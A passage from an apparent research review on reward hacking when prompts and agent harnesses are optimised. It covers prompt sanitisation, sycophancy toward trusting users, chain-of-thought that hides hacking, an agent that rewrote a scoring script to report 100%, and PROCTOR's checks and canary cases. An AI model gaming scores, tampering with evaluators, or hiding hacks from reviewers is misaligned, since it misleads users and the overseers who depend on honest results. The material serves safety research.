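Under the rare-error metric, a little selection raises the true reward considerably. The true reward peaks at 0.680 with n = 8, where best-of-n returns c more than half the time. Larger samples contain d and e more often. At n = 64, the metric score is 0.933 but the true reward drops to 0.354, and it approaches 0.100 as nearly every returned answer becomes e. The flexible method follows the same pattern, with a peak of about 0.666. The prompt-like method ends at 0.603, just past its peak, because its budget runs out before it can put most of the probability on e.

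With the common-error metric, prompts no longer look like the safer choice. This metric gives its highest score to the answer that the worker already gives half the time, so the prompt-like method only has to make that answer more frequent. The true reward falls to about 0.042, and no amount of optimisation improves on the starting behaviour.

When a metric's error lies close to what the worker already does, a small movement can do a lot of damage, because nearly all of the movement can go into exploiting the error. The prompt-like method moved 1.22 under the rare-error metric and 0.44 under the common-error one, but the shorter move did much more damage. Both results were within the bound, which limits the change in the gap to 0.78 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The actual changes were 0.20 and 0.39.

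Real prompts don't shift behaviour along one fixed line, and an example with only five answers leaves out what makes language difficult. The example proves that a restricted method can do severe damage, but it doesn't show how often real prompts do.

### Reinforcement learning against search without training

The closest experiment on language models is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which treats written rules as an imperfect metric. The points earned are the score, and the rule's purpose is the true goal. Of the paper's 72 simulated environments, 32 use real regulations as they stood before a known loophole was closed, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds.

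In each environment, the model reads the rules and the scoring, then writes a strategy. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out what would happen and awards points. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule that closes it, so the model has to find another. Nobody asks the model to look for loopholes. The airline environment rewards cheap travel. One strategy there was to book a longer trip that costs less, get off at the connection and carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final airport.

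The team compared four methods, each with 60 rollouts per environment and the same starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reinforcement learning updated the weights ten times, once after every six strategies. Best-of-n sampled all 60 strategies at once from the starting model. IterPrompt also kept the weights fixed but showed the model the growing list of added rules. EvoPrompt, originally a prompt optimiser, was used here to evolve the strategies themselves by combining and mutating earlier ones.

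The table gives recall, the average percentage of known fixes that match a loophole the method found.

| Method | Real regulations (32) | Planted loopholes (20) | Planted loopholes, fictional (20) | Average over all 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |

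Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, where it also had the highest precision (91%, compared with 84% for best-of-n). It matched EvoPrompt on the planted loopholes, but was well behind both EvoPrompt and best-of-n on the fictional ones. Across all environments, it led EvoPrompt by about one point. Liu and colleagues emphasise the real regulations because each contains several loopholes, so a method that keeps adapting has more to find.

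With 60 samples and no feedback, the untrained model found more than half of the real loopholes. They may have been easy to find partly because people had already written about them, and the model's training data may have included those accounts. As in the five-answer example, much of what the metric wrongly rewarded was close to the model's starting behaviour.

What the model learned through reinforcement learning also carried over. After training on the real regulations alone, its best saved version beat models trained directly on the planted and fictional environments by more than 15 points, though choosing the best of several saved versions inflates that lead.

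In the paper's most striking result, from an environment about social-media engagement, reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as many points as IterPrompt's best strategy, which scored 720. That ratio needs careful interpretation. The environment awards a point for every thousand views, with no upper limit, so a strategy with a very large predicted audience can multiply the score without being a proportionally more serious exploit. Other environments count different things, such as dollars saved on a fare. The ratio also compares reinforcement learning with IterPrompt, which had the lowest average recall of the four. Wahi too warns against treating the figure as a general multiplier for reinforcement learning.

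Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In three environments, average recall was between 0.67 and 0.73 with the penalty and 0.70 without it. This is consistent with the bound on the gap, which depends on how large d actually is. Ten small updates may not have moved the model far even without the penalty, in which case penalising d would have had little effect. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty worked much like stopping the training early.

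None of the four methods wrote a reusable prompt for a worker, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about prompt optimisers. GEPA's lead over GRPO on several tasks is also inconclusive, because GEPA received written feedback and GRPO only a score. Wahi suggests that such comparisons mix up the behaviours a method can produce, how quickly its search finds them, and how much information the feedback contains. To separate these factors, an experiment would have to give all the methods the same feedback, budget and metric, then measure task quality with a check that none of them had optimised against.

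## Reading and removing a hack in an optimised prompt

A prompt optimiser that finds an exploit has to pass it to the worker as written instructions, so the exploit should be readable in the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll propose using this advantage over weight training. They run GEPA on a flawed reward, read the prompt it produces and delete the sentences that describe the hack.

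Caleb Biddulph did the work as a fellow of MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment with mentors. He and Micah Carroll released the preprint in February 2026 and an improved version in June. Their announcement of the paper gives the direction of each effect but no rates or scores to show its size.

### Why the strategy ends up in words

Suppose a chatbot earns more reward for agreeing with users who tend to trust it. Under reinforcement learning, the model can learn to do this without ever stating it. GEPA's optimiser can change the worker's behaviour only by rewriting its prompt, so to make the worker agree with trusting users but not others, it has to write down how to recognise the trusting ones.

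Biddulph and Carroll use the term "legible learning" for methods that store what they learn in a form people can read. They expect the same benefit from optimising the harness, because people can also read code. The programs that RoboPhD evolves are legible in this sense, although a long program takes more effort to check than a page of instructions. Engineers can also debug text and give an old prompt to a new model, whereas a memory stored as vectors may be useless to any model except the one that produced it.

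Reading a strategy directly from the weights still mostly fails. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a model to describe what a weight update had taught. When tested on new updates, the model wrote 100 descriptions of each. A judge accepted at least one of them for only 2% of the updates that taught knowledge and 16% of those that taught behaviour. A reviewer would also have to work out which of the 100 was right.

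The usual way to look for hacks in a trained model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Some models run without one, and a model doesn't need to write out a decision that it can make in a single step. A reviewer also sees reasoning only for inputs the model has already received, so a rare input may still trigger a hack the reviewer hasn't seen. And when the reasoning does reveal a hack, the reviewer can't remove it by editing text.

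A chain of thought can also mislead. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat an earlier study of reward hacking. When trained with a penalty for drifting from their starting behaviour, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

### Three rewards with a built-in flaw

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings, each with a reward that a worker can exploit.

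*Hinted multiple choice* uses questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer on those questions and to the correct answer on the rest. Some hints are fake Python scripts that appear to grade the worker's answer. As an invented example, suppose the worker can answer 80% of the questions correctly. If it ignores the hints, it earns the reward on about 40% of all questions. If it follows them, it earns the reward on 90%, but its real accuracy falls from 80% to 40%.

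In *Targeted sycophancy*, simulated users bring the worker false or speculative ideas. The worker also sees "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show that some users have followed AI advice without question and others are sceptical. The reward favours agreement with the trusting users, so the worker scores higher by identifying them and encouraging their delusions. The setting imitates what can happen when a company trains a chatbot on user approval.

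In *Word chain*, the worker has to link words through familiar phrases. ROCK leads to ROLL by "rock and roll", and ROLL leads to DICE by "roll the dice". The worker also has to criticise its own links, and an LLM judge reads this criticism before grading them. If the worker admits that a link is weak, the judge can reject it, so the worker scores higher by claiming that every link is sound.

### Optimised prompts against chains of thought

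For each setting, Biddulph and Carroll compared workers using GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, across a range of hacking rates. The range matters because a worker that rarely hacks gives a reader little to find. They checked whether GEPA's prompt described the hack and whether the trained models' chain of thought mentioned it.

A large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. In all three settings, trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, the trained models only sometimes stated in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, and they very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust.

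Two features of the comparison favour prompts. First, it uses settings where a worker can hack without thinking it through, so its chain of thought is least likely to reveal the hack. Biddulph and Carroll say that hacks of coding tests usually need planning and therefore usually show up in the reasoning. Second, a prompt counts as revealing if it describes the hack once, whereas a trained model has to mention it in answer after answer. This second difference is a real advantage for a reviewer, since one document covers every input. But it also means that the measured gap partly reflects how much text each method gives a reader to check, as well as how openly that text describes the hack.

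### What sanitising removes

The sycophancy prompt shows how explicit GEPA's instructions can be. It tells the worker to scan the memories and classify each user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". For a Believer, the worker should treat the suspicion as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The prompt also has rules on style, such as heavy use of bold type.

*Prompt sanitisation* deletes the instructions that describe a hack and keeps the rest. The table shows a shortened paraphrase of the sycophancy prompt before and after this step.

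| Part of the prompt | Before sanitising | After sanitising |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting users | Class users who consult professionals and check facts as Skeptics, and those who act on advice without review as Believers | Deleted |
| Answer for Skeptics | Say that there is no scientific evidence, and cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue | Kept, now for every user |
| Answer for Believers | Say that credible evidence supports the idea, and cite covert surveillance and quantum mechanics | Deleted |
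| Advice | Sound professional but fit the chosen version of reality, with therapy for one group and encryption for the other | Sound professional, with therapy as the example |

In the experiments, a language model edited the prompts to remove hacks. Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could do this instead, because each search ends in a single prompt. After sanitising, the metric score generally fell, the true reward rose and the worker hacked less often. They could measure the true reward because they had designed the flaw.

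They also claim that sanitising preserves the legitimate gains, and testing this requires a comparison with the starting prompt. The next table continues the invented example of the hinted questions. Here the optimiser adds a useful rule that raises the worker's accuracy from 80% to 84%, and another rule to follow the hints.

| Prompt | Metric score | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 40% | 80% |
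| Optimised, with both rules | 92% | 42% |
| Sanitised, with the useful rule only | 42% | 84% |
| Sanitised too far, with neither rule | 40% | 80% |

Both kinds of deletion lower the metric and roughly double the real accuracy compared with the optimised prompt. Readers can tell whether anything useful remains only by comparing the results with the first row.

The table also shows why sanitising has to come after the search. A loop that compares metric scores would reject the sanitised prompt, which scores 50 points lower, and keep the hack. A developer who has only the metric will also see the sanitised prompt as a failure.

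A sanitised prompt can still have faults. The shortened sycophancy prompt instructs the worker to tell every user that there is no scientific evidence. That suits a test where the users' ideas are false or speculative, but a chatbot would be giving bad advice if it said this to a user who really had found a hidden camera. The optimiser learned this instruction from an unrepresentative set of users, and deleting the hack does not correct it.

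### Learning from a trained teacher

GEPA may miss strategies that reinforcement learning finds, because it makes a few large changes to a text rather than many small changes to the weights. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning on the same task, then showed its answers to GEPA's optimiser as examples. This improved GEPA's results, even when the optimiser saw only the teacher's answers and not its reasoning. The method could therefore work with a teacher that reasons unintelligibly or not at all.

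Prompt search with a teacher is also a way to study a model that has already been trained. If the optimiser can write a prompt that makes an untrained worker behave like the teacher, that prompt may describe what the training taught. It may also be wrong, because two strategies can earn the same reward. On the word chains, for example, a worker might learn either to leave out its criticism or to replace it with praise, and a judge could reward both.

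Such a description can help developers fix a flawed reward before anyone trains a model on it. If the prompt tells the worker to follow the hints, a developer could remove the hints from the training data. If it tells the worker to assess its own work confidently, the developer could hide the worker's commentary from the judge. Prompts can also reveal harmless features of a reward. GEPA's sycophancy prompts often told the worker to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matches an instruction in that setting's reward to suggest talking to a human.

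### Making a prompt short enough to check

A hack is easy to miss in a long prompt, even one in plain English, and optimised prompts are often long and repetitive. Singhal and colleagues found that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% of the text in prompts from their own optimiser.

Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed an automatic method that removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. On the sycophancy prompt, it removed the style rules and the fixed order of paragraphs, and left the sorting of users and the two kinds of answer. A method like this should keep the hack because the hack raises the reward, so the hack makes up more of the shortened prompt.

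Shortening can also delete useful instructions that the metric ignores. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the worker not to repeat card numbers, but the judge never checks for them. Deleting that instruction doesn't lower the reward, so a shortener may remove it. A shortened prompt is therefore safer as a guide for the reviewer than as the prompt used with customers. Biddulph and Carroll ran shortening and sanitising as separate experiments, although a developer could combine them.

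### Strategies that no prompt captured

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA, by contrast, outperformed reinforcement learning in the tests by Agrawal and colleagues. The difference may come partly from the feedback, since GEPA received written explanations in those tests, while the optimiser Biddulph and Carroll describe reads answers and reward values.

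Biddulph and Carroll suggest another reason, which is that some strategies are hard to put into words. Training can adjust a model's tone in tiny steps to suit a particular judge, whereas an instruction such as "sound authoritative" is less precise. If they are right, the prompt leaves out the part of the strategy that a reader would most need help to see. It would also mean that a prompt search that finds no exploit is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on the same reward would find none.

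Readers of the announcement proposed several ways to measure what the prompts miss. One was to repeat each search with different random seeds. If five searches all produce prompts that describe the same exploit, the reward almost certainly encourages it. Five different descriptions would mean that any single prompt gives only a partial picture. Another proposal was to take the difference between the internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it reads and writes) of the trained model and those of the prompted one. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can sometimes label, might then show what the prompt had left out. Researchers could add the missing idea to the prompt and run GEPA again.

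Biddulph replied that he would like to try these directions but was not sure how the work on activations would go. He had also promised a further post on legible learning. His list of posts, which runs to June 2026, does not include one.

Another proposal was to reduce the computation a worker needs to process a long prompt on every call. Developers could store the processed form of the sanitised prompt and reuse it, or train the worker to behave as if it had the prompt. Training would put the behaviour back into the weights, including any effect of the prompt that the reviewer had overlooked. The reviewed text would still be a record of what the training was meant to teach, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide.

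### Hacks that the worker already had

An optimised prompt describes a change from the worker's starting behaviour. If the worker already hacks without being told to, the optimiser doesn't need to add an instruction to hack, so the prompt may not mention it.

This happened in an early version of the word-chain setting. The task asked the worker to explain the strength of each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimisation the worker often left out criticism, which could lower its score. Biddulph and Carroll changed the request so that the worker had to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The worker then criticised the phrases honestly by default, and a prompt had to discourage this to raise the score.

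The fix worked because they knew which hack to look for. Wahi gives an abstract example of the same situation, a metric that overrates the worker's most common answer. New models often have habits from reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a clean prompt may be less reassuring with them than with a model that has had no such training. Measuring how often the worker hacks under the starting prompt would catch some of these cases, if there is a test for the hack.

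### Leftover wording that still works

Sometimes the sanitising model deleted the main description of a hack but left phrases that brought it back indirectly. Hacking became less frequent in these cases without disappearing. Biddulph and Carroll found three kinds of remnant:

- Worked examples that show the hack without naming it.
- On the hinted questions, a line that calls the worker "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When the hint was a fake grading script, the worker copied the answer from it more often.
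- In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID". A worker that writes in this vocabulary tends to endorse the user's belief with pseudoscience.

None of these lines mentions a hack. Wahi distinguishes a readable text from the behaviour it produces. The jargon rule, for example, is clearly worded, but its effect depends on what the worker associates with those words. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reviewer would probably notice the odd passages and ask whether they could be hacks. A line about grading scripts is odd in instructions for answering academic questions, but a list of technical terms is easier to mistake for a matter of style.

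Running the sanitised prompt is a firmer check, and the deleted text can guide it. The sycophancy prompt gave a rule for sorting users, so a developer could send the worker the same claim from two users who differ only in their memories. If the answers disagree about whether the claim is true, some of the remaining text still makes the worker sort users. A prompt that keeps the jargon rule might pass this test because the rule leads the worker to endorse both users' beliefs, so the developer also has to compare the answers with what is known about the claim. A developer could not design this test as directly from the weights of a model trained on the same reward, because the weights contain no written rule.

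### Prompts that nobody can read

GEPA's prompts are in English because a language model writes them. Other search methods choose a prompt's tokens directly. One of the best known, GCG, uses a model's weights to estimate which token swaps would make a chosen output more likely. It tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The procedure doesn't favour real words, so the result can look like random characters.

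*Intriguing properties of language models* calls such a string the "evil twin" of an ordinary prompt. In its example, the question "What are the risks of AI?" and a jumble of English fragments and Cyrillic letters both lead the model to begin a list of problems with AI. The jumble contains the words "problem" and "LLM", so a reader could guess the subject but not the request. Most tokens in such prompts are rarer in the model's training data than those in ordinary prompts. A few tokens, mostly nouns and punctuation, have an outsized influence on the output.

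Whether a prompt is readable therefore depends on what wrote it, since a strategy stored as text can still be unreadable. Unreadable prompts are the lesser danger because a reviewer can reject a string of nonsense on sight, while a remnant such as the jargon rule is more likely to get through. GCG-style search also requires access to the worker's weights.

### Training the optimiser on the score

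Biddulph and Carroll suggest several ways to close the gap with reinforcement learning, including using reinforcement learning to train the optimiser to write better prompts and training the teacher to explain what it has learned. They do not expect an optimiser like GEPA's to produce illegible prompts unless someone trains it to.

Training the optimiser on the score would remove one safeguard against illegible prompts, though it would not aim to produce them. GEPA's optimiser has fixed weights, so it writes the kind of English it learned before the search began, and the score only determines which drafts are kept. If the score also changes the optimiser's weights, any wording that works better on the worker becomes more common, whether or not a person can follow it. The evil twins show that a worker can respond to a nonsensical string much as it does to a clear sentence, so training on the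 score alone would not favour the sentence.

The nearest evidence comes from Sakana AI's Conductor, a model trained to instruct other models. The instructions that Nielsen and colleagues reproduce are in ordinary English, but the Conductor's training was short and did not reward obscure wording.

Penalising the optimiser for drifting from its original style could keep its language normal. But the models that hacked while their written reasoning looked honest had trained under a similar penalty, so normal language doesn't guarantee an honest account. Prompts do have one advantage, which is that a worker with fixed weights gets every new strategy from the prompt, whereas a trained model can hack without using its chain of thought. The information must therefore be somewhere in the text, though perhaps only as a cue that the worker picks up and a person overlooks.

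The risk grows if the reviewer's verdict is part of the reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an optimiser writes 100 prompts that cause hacking, of which 95 describe the hack plainly and five only hint at it. A reviewer who rejects 99% of the plain prompts and 20% of the others would let through about one plain prompt and four that hint. Training on the prompts that pass would teach the optimiser to hint at hacks more often.

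Researchers generally avoid training a model against the tool they use to inspect it, because the model may learn to defeat the tool. One reader of the announcement argued that prompt optimisation avoids this problem because the model earns its reward by writing better prompts, so training improves its use of readable text. That holds as long as the reward depends only on the worker's results and the reviewer edits the prompt after the search.

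Another reader compared the approach to imitative generalisation, an earlier proposal for questions that people cannot answer themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* addresses the concern that a model trained on human answers will keep giving human-like answers, even when it could give better ones. It proposes searching for a written body of knowledge that helps people answer questions with known answers, then having people apply it to harder questions. That method works only if people understand the text, whereas an optimised prompt has to work only on the worker, so nothing in the search itself penalises a prompt that people misread.

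## Safeguards inside the optimisation loop

Sanitising removes a hack from a finished prompt, while other safeguards act during the search to keep a gamed prompt from becoming the starting point for the next round. The most fully described set is PROCTOR, which Wahi presents as his response to the four field failures. It divides the work among several models, lets simple programs overrule them, keeps some test cases hidden, and includes at least one case with a reference answer that a worker would not give if it did the task honestly.

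### Four separate jobs

In a simple loop, a single agent may read the files, propose a change, judge it and install it. PROCTOR gives these jobs to different components:

1. The critic reads the current prompt and the failed training cases, then diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis to justify its edit.
2. The drafter turns the diagnosis into a few small edits.
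3. The reviewer, which Wahi calls the Teacher, reads the edits. It grades whether they apply beyond the training cases, fit the prompt's structure, stay concise and give the worker instructions it can carry out.
4. The orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the evaluations, keeps the files and installs the edits that pass.

The critic, drafter and reviewer only exchange text with the orchestrator. They cannot open files, so they cannot search for stored answers, and they start each iteration with no memory of the last. Only the prompt and a scorecard carry over, and a person can read both.

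This division prevents one faulty component from both writing and installing a bad edit. The components may still overlook the same things, because they all run on models from one family. The division also gives up abilities that other optimisers rely on. On the payment-processing questions described earlier, a single model call without tools never produced an improvement, while an agent that could query the database and test its drafts more than doubled the starting score.

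Wahi is most uneasy about the reviewer, which is itself an LLM judge and reads text that another model wrote to win its approval. After a rejection, the drafter can try again, up to three times, using the earlier objections. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or the drafter may have learned what this reviewer accepts, just as an optimised prompt can adapt to a flawed judge.

The reviewer stays because no program can do its main job, telling memorisation from expertise. For example, an edit might tell the worker to reject any contract term longer than 24 months. The rule will hold for new contracts if the limit comes from a published standard, but it is memorised if the drafter inferred it because three failed cases happened to exceed 24 months. The wording is the same either way, so the reviewer has to judge where the rule came from.

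Copied text is easier to find. The reviewer looks for runs of about ten words that also appear in a training case, and for names or identifiers that appear in only one case. A check like this would probably have caught the answer key that Lumer and colleagues found in their winning prompt. It would miss a memorised pattern that the drafter had rephrased in general terms.

### Checks that overrule the reviewer

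Before the reviewer sees an edit, the orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. They reject an edit if it

- adds more than one worked example,
- changes more than two instructions, or more than five when the critic has asked for a restructuring,
- tells the worker to read files, search, run commands or call outside services, or
- leaves a prompt that the harness can no longer parse, or that asks for a different output format.

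Write M(p) = 1 if the proposed edit p passes these checks, and T(p) = 1 if the reviewer approves it. The orchestrator installs the edit only if both equal 1, so the reviewer's approval cannot rescue an edit that fails a mechanical check. The orchestrator then runs the training cases again and keeps the edit only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the pass rate on the training cases, S is the old prompt and S ⊕ p is the edited one. If the rate falls, the critic reads the newly failed cases and the drafter tries to repair the edit. After three failed attempts, the orchestrator restores the old prompt.

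Over about 50 iterations on ten sets of cases, Wahi's log recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

| Event in the log | Count |
|---|---|
| An installed edit lowered the training pass rate | 6 |
| An edit told the worker to read files or run commands | 3 |
| An edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| A worker passed a case with an impossible answer | 1 |

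The total overstates what the mechanical checks achieved. The six edits that lowered the pass rate had already passed those checks, and the reviewer had approved them. One of them cut a set's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The orchestrator caught them by running the cases again, which any loop that compares scores would do. The two edits with too many examples came from a mismatch between the instructions that every component reads, which allow three examples per turn, and the program, which allows one. A drafter that follows its instructions can therefore fail a check that they don't describe.

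By Wahi's own account, only a human audit caught the placeholder incident. The impossible case seems to be the early run in which workers copied stored answers, before anyone had deliberately planted such a case. The three remaining edits, all of which told workers to use tools, are therefore the clearest examples of a mechanical check catching a problem.

The log has no count of the reviewer's own rejections, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown. Wahi leaves PROCTOR's performance as an optimiser, including a comparison with a control optimiser, to a companion paper. None of the safeguards intervened on the largest set, which had 100 cases. He describes them as insurance against rare but damaging events.

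Mechanical checks catch only what their designers listed. The check for tool use matches known phrases, so an edit that uses other wording to send the worker to the same files will pass. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve agent harnesses, therefore adds an audit of a change's meaning as well as its wording. Caps on examples and edits slow the build-up of memorised cases, but they don't limit how far a single sentence can change the worker's behaviour, as explained in the discussion of the divergence bound.

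### Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach

PROCTOR runs workers in a clean environment without file access or tools, so they can't copy stored answers whatever the prompt tells them to do. The restriction can also break legitimate prompts. Four cases stalled because the prompt told the worker to read a reference file before starting, and the worker kept trying. The drafter fixed two of them by adding a line lower in the prompt that told the worker not to call unavailable tools. All four passed when it moved that instruction to the top and marked it as overriding the others.

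An optimiser that edits code can also attack the scoring program. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tested this deliberately. The researchers normally evaluate each version in its own container, an isolated environment, and restore protected files from a clean copy. When they removed both protections, the agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Meta-Harness, the optimiser whose agent reads past logs, has no hard rule in its code to protect such files. *Harmony Harness* concludes that the protection has to sit outside anything the optimiser can edit.

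*Evo-Bench* shows that an optimiser can have wide access without giving the worker the same access. Its optimising agent may read the validation cases, their expected answers and the worker's traces, and may use a command line and the web, but it can write only to its own workspace and the worker's harness. This access lets it investigate failures in ways that PROCTOR's critic cannot. Each worker receives a fixed copy of the harness, a version of the task without answers and an empty workspace. The agent can still write answers into the harness, so this design needs a separate check for memorisation.

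### Held-out cases the optimiser never sees

PROCTOR splits each set of cases once, before the search begins. It holds out about a fifth of them and keeps the same proportion of passing and failing cases in both parts. The critic, drafter and reviewer never see the held-out cases. After each iteration, the orchestrator sees only the pass rate on those cases.

The 100-case set was split into 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases (nine cases) and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two cases). Wahi says this is the only result for which he would defend a claim that the gains generalise. With one fewer held-out success, the held-out rise would have been 5.3 points, and rerunning an unchanged set often changed the result by one case. The similar rises are encouraging, but the real gain could be much smaller.

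Seven of the ten sets have fewer than 20 cases, so for these PROCTOR relies on the mechanical checks and the reviewer instead of a held-out set. In a held-out set of only four to eight cases, a single case accounts for 12 to 25 points of the score.

Even a bare pass rate reveals information about the held-out set if people act on it. Wahi notes in a theoretical paper that aggregate feedback can leak through repeated choices about which prompt to keep or when to stop. A held-out set used this way becomes a second validation set. With only 19 cases, the top-scoring of five prompts that are all 70% accurate would look up to 12 points better than it is.

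In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction on Meta-Harness. The agent could see each version's average score on a validation set but no individual results. Choosing the version with the best validation score, rather than the best score on the search tasks, helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in 6. If helping and hurting were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur more than a fifth of the time.

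Hidden cases also don't catch a shortcut that works on every case from the same source. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, the simulated household, the optimising agent worked on five worker models in turn. For each of the two smallest, it wrote a program that never calls the worker. The program for the smallest lists 47 objects and where they are usually found, and gives fixed recipes, such as cooling an object by putting it in the fridge. Both programs solved every search task, and neither did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, probably because new ALFWorld tasks use the same objects and sentence patterns.

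Ding and colleagues therefore divide each gain into three parts. An analysis agent looks for shortcuts in the evolved harness and disables them, and a person checks its choices. The researchers attribute the resulting drop in score to overfitting. They then give the starting harness as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote, and attribute the rise in its score to extra computation. The remaining gain may be a general improvement.

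On LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, one 4-billion-parameter worker's score rose by 51 points. About 40 of those points disappeared when the shortcuts were removed, about 6 came from extra computation, and the remaining 6 or so had neither source. Across 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

The same experiments tested SkillOpt, an optimiser with built-in safeguards that Lumer and colleagues point to as a way to limit memorisation. SkillOpt tells its editing model to write only general rules and filters out proposals tied to particular examples. It also accepts only small edits that pass a test on held-out cases. With the same 4-billion-parameter worker, shortcuts made up 44% of SkillOpt's gain on ALFWorld, compared with 93% of Meta-Harness's. On LiveMath, the shares were 88% for SkillOpt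 and 78% for Meta-Harness. Several optimisers found a shortcut on LiveMath, where the same option tends to be correct. A rule that favours that option mentions no particular problem, so a filter for copied examples would let it through.

Dividing the gain into three parts depends on recognising shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat the overfitting share as a minimum and the remainder as a maximum. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, they found no shortcuts or extra computation in two evolved harnesses, so they counted the whole gain as the remainder. But both harnesses did worse than the starting version on held-out tasks.

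### Canary cases

A canary case is a test item that no honest solver can pass. The idea came from the badly written case that exposed the stored answers in Wahi's contract set. That case's reference answer required the worker to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. PROCTOR now deliberately includes such cases, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result.

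A canary detects a leak without anyone having to know how the leak works, whereas the check for tool use relies on recognising a phrase. One canary per set is enough if every answer leaks, as in Wahi's early runs, but it is a weak test if the worker cheats only some of the time. If the worker copies the answer on a random 30% of cases, one canary has a 30% chance of catching it, and five canaries have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

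Canaries miss many kinds of gaming. A phrase that raises the judge's score does not produce the impossible answer, and neither does deleting correct rules to match a wrong label. A worker might also recognise a canary and fail it deliberately, which Wahi has not observed but does not rule out.

The critic would treat a canary in the training set as a failure, and the drafter might write a rule to fix it, such as one that reports full stops as violations. If the rule works, the alarm goes off, but otherwise the loop wastes edits on an answer nobody wants. Wahi's theoretical paper recommends reporting canary results separately from the quality score, since an invalid item would distort the score the optimiser is trying to raise. He also treats a pass as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating, because an ambiguous case or an evaluator fault could produce one.

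Researchers use the same principle to measure cheating in code. According to *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the ImpossibleBench benchmark gives models programming tasks whose written description contradicts the tests, so a model that passes the tests must have disregarded the description.

### Repairing the judge

Wahi also tried to make a judge more accurate. The judge rated 54 codebases from 1 to 5, and when it was wrong, its ratings were too high. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained hardcoded passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as "defensive". Over six rounds, Wahi changed the judge's prompt and compared its ratings with reference ratings.

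| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Codebases, of 54 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for server code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for interface code that never closes its subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
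| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The reasons can affect the score only if the judge writes them first.

The gain is 9.3 points over round 5 but only 5.6 points, or three of the 54 codebases, over the original rubric. A percentage measured on 54 codebases has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the gain over the original could be due to chance, although the mean error also fell. Wahi did not try the new order with the original rubric, so the effect of the order alone is known only for the round 5 rubric. The reference ratings for 39 of the codebases came from a model, so closer agreement with them may not mean closer agreement with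 people.

Wahi concludes that a judge may ignore advice in a rubric but cannot avoid a fixed output order. He proposes extending this to a judge with four roles. The first would list the facts, the next two would argue for a high score and a low score, and the last would decide. Certain verified defects would automatically cap the score. He has not tested the design.

A judge can also overfit to its reference ratings. One judge prompt reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 codebases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the prompt matched the reference ratings on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Part of the difference may come from the labels, since engineers rated the tuning codebases and the model rated the rest.

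PROCTOR has no mechanical remedy for some of the judge's faults. In one contract, the worker reported an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not reporting a stray semicolon in the same clause. The judge also failed the sound explanation, described earlier, that lacked a standard phrase. Wahi lists both faults as open. The fixed preamble exploited the second one. If an optimiser added such a preamble again, neither the four mechanical checks nor the hidden cases would catch it, so detecting it takes a separate measure of quality.

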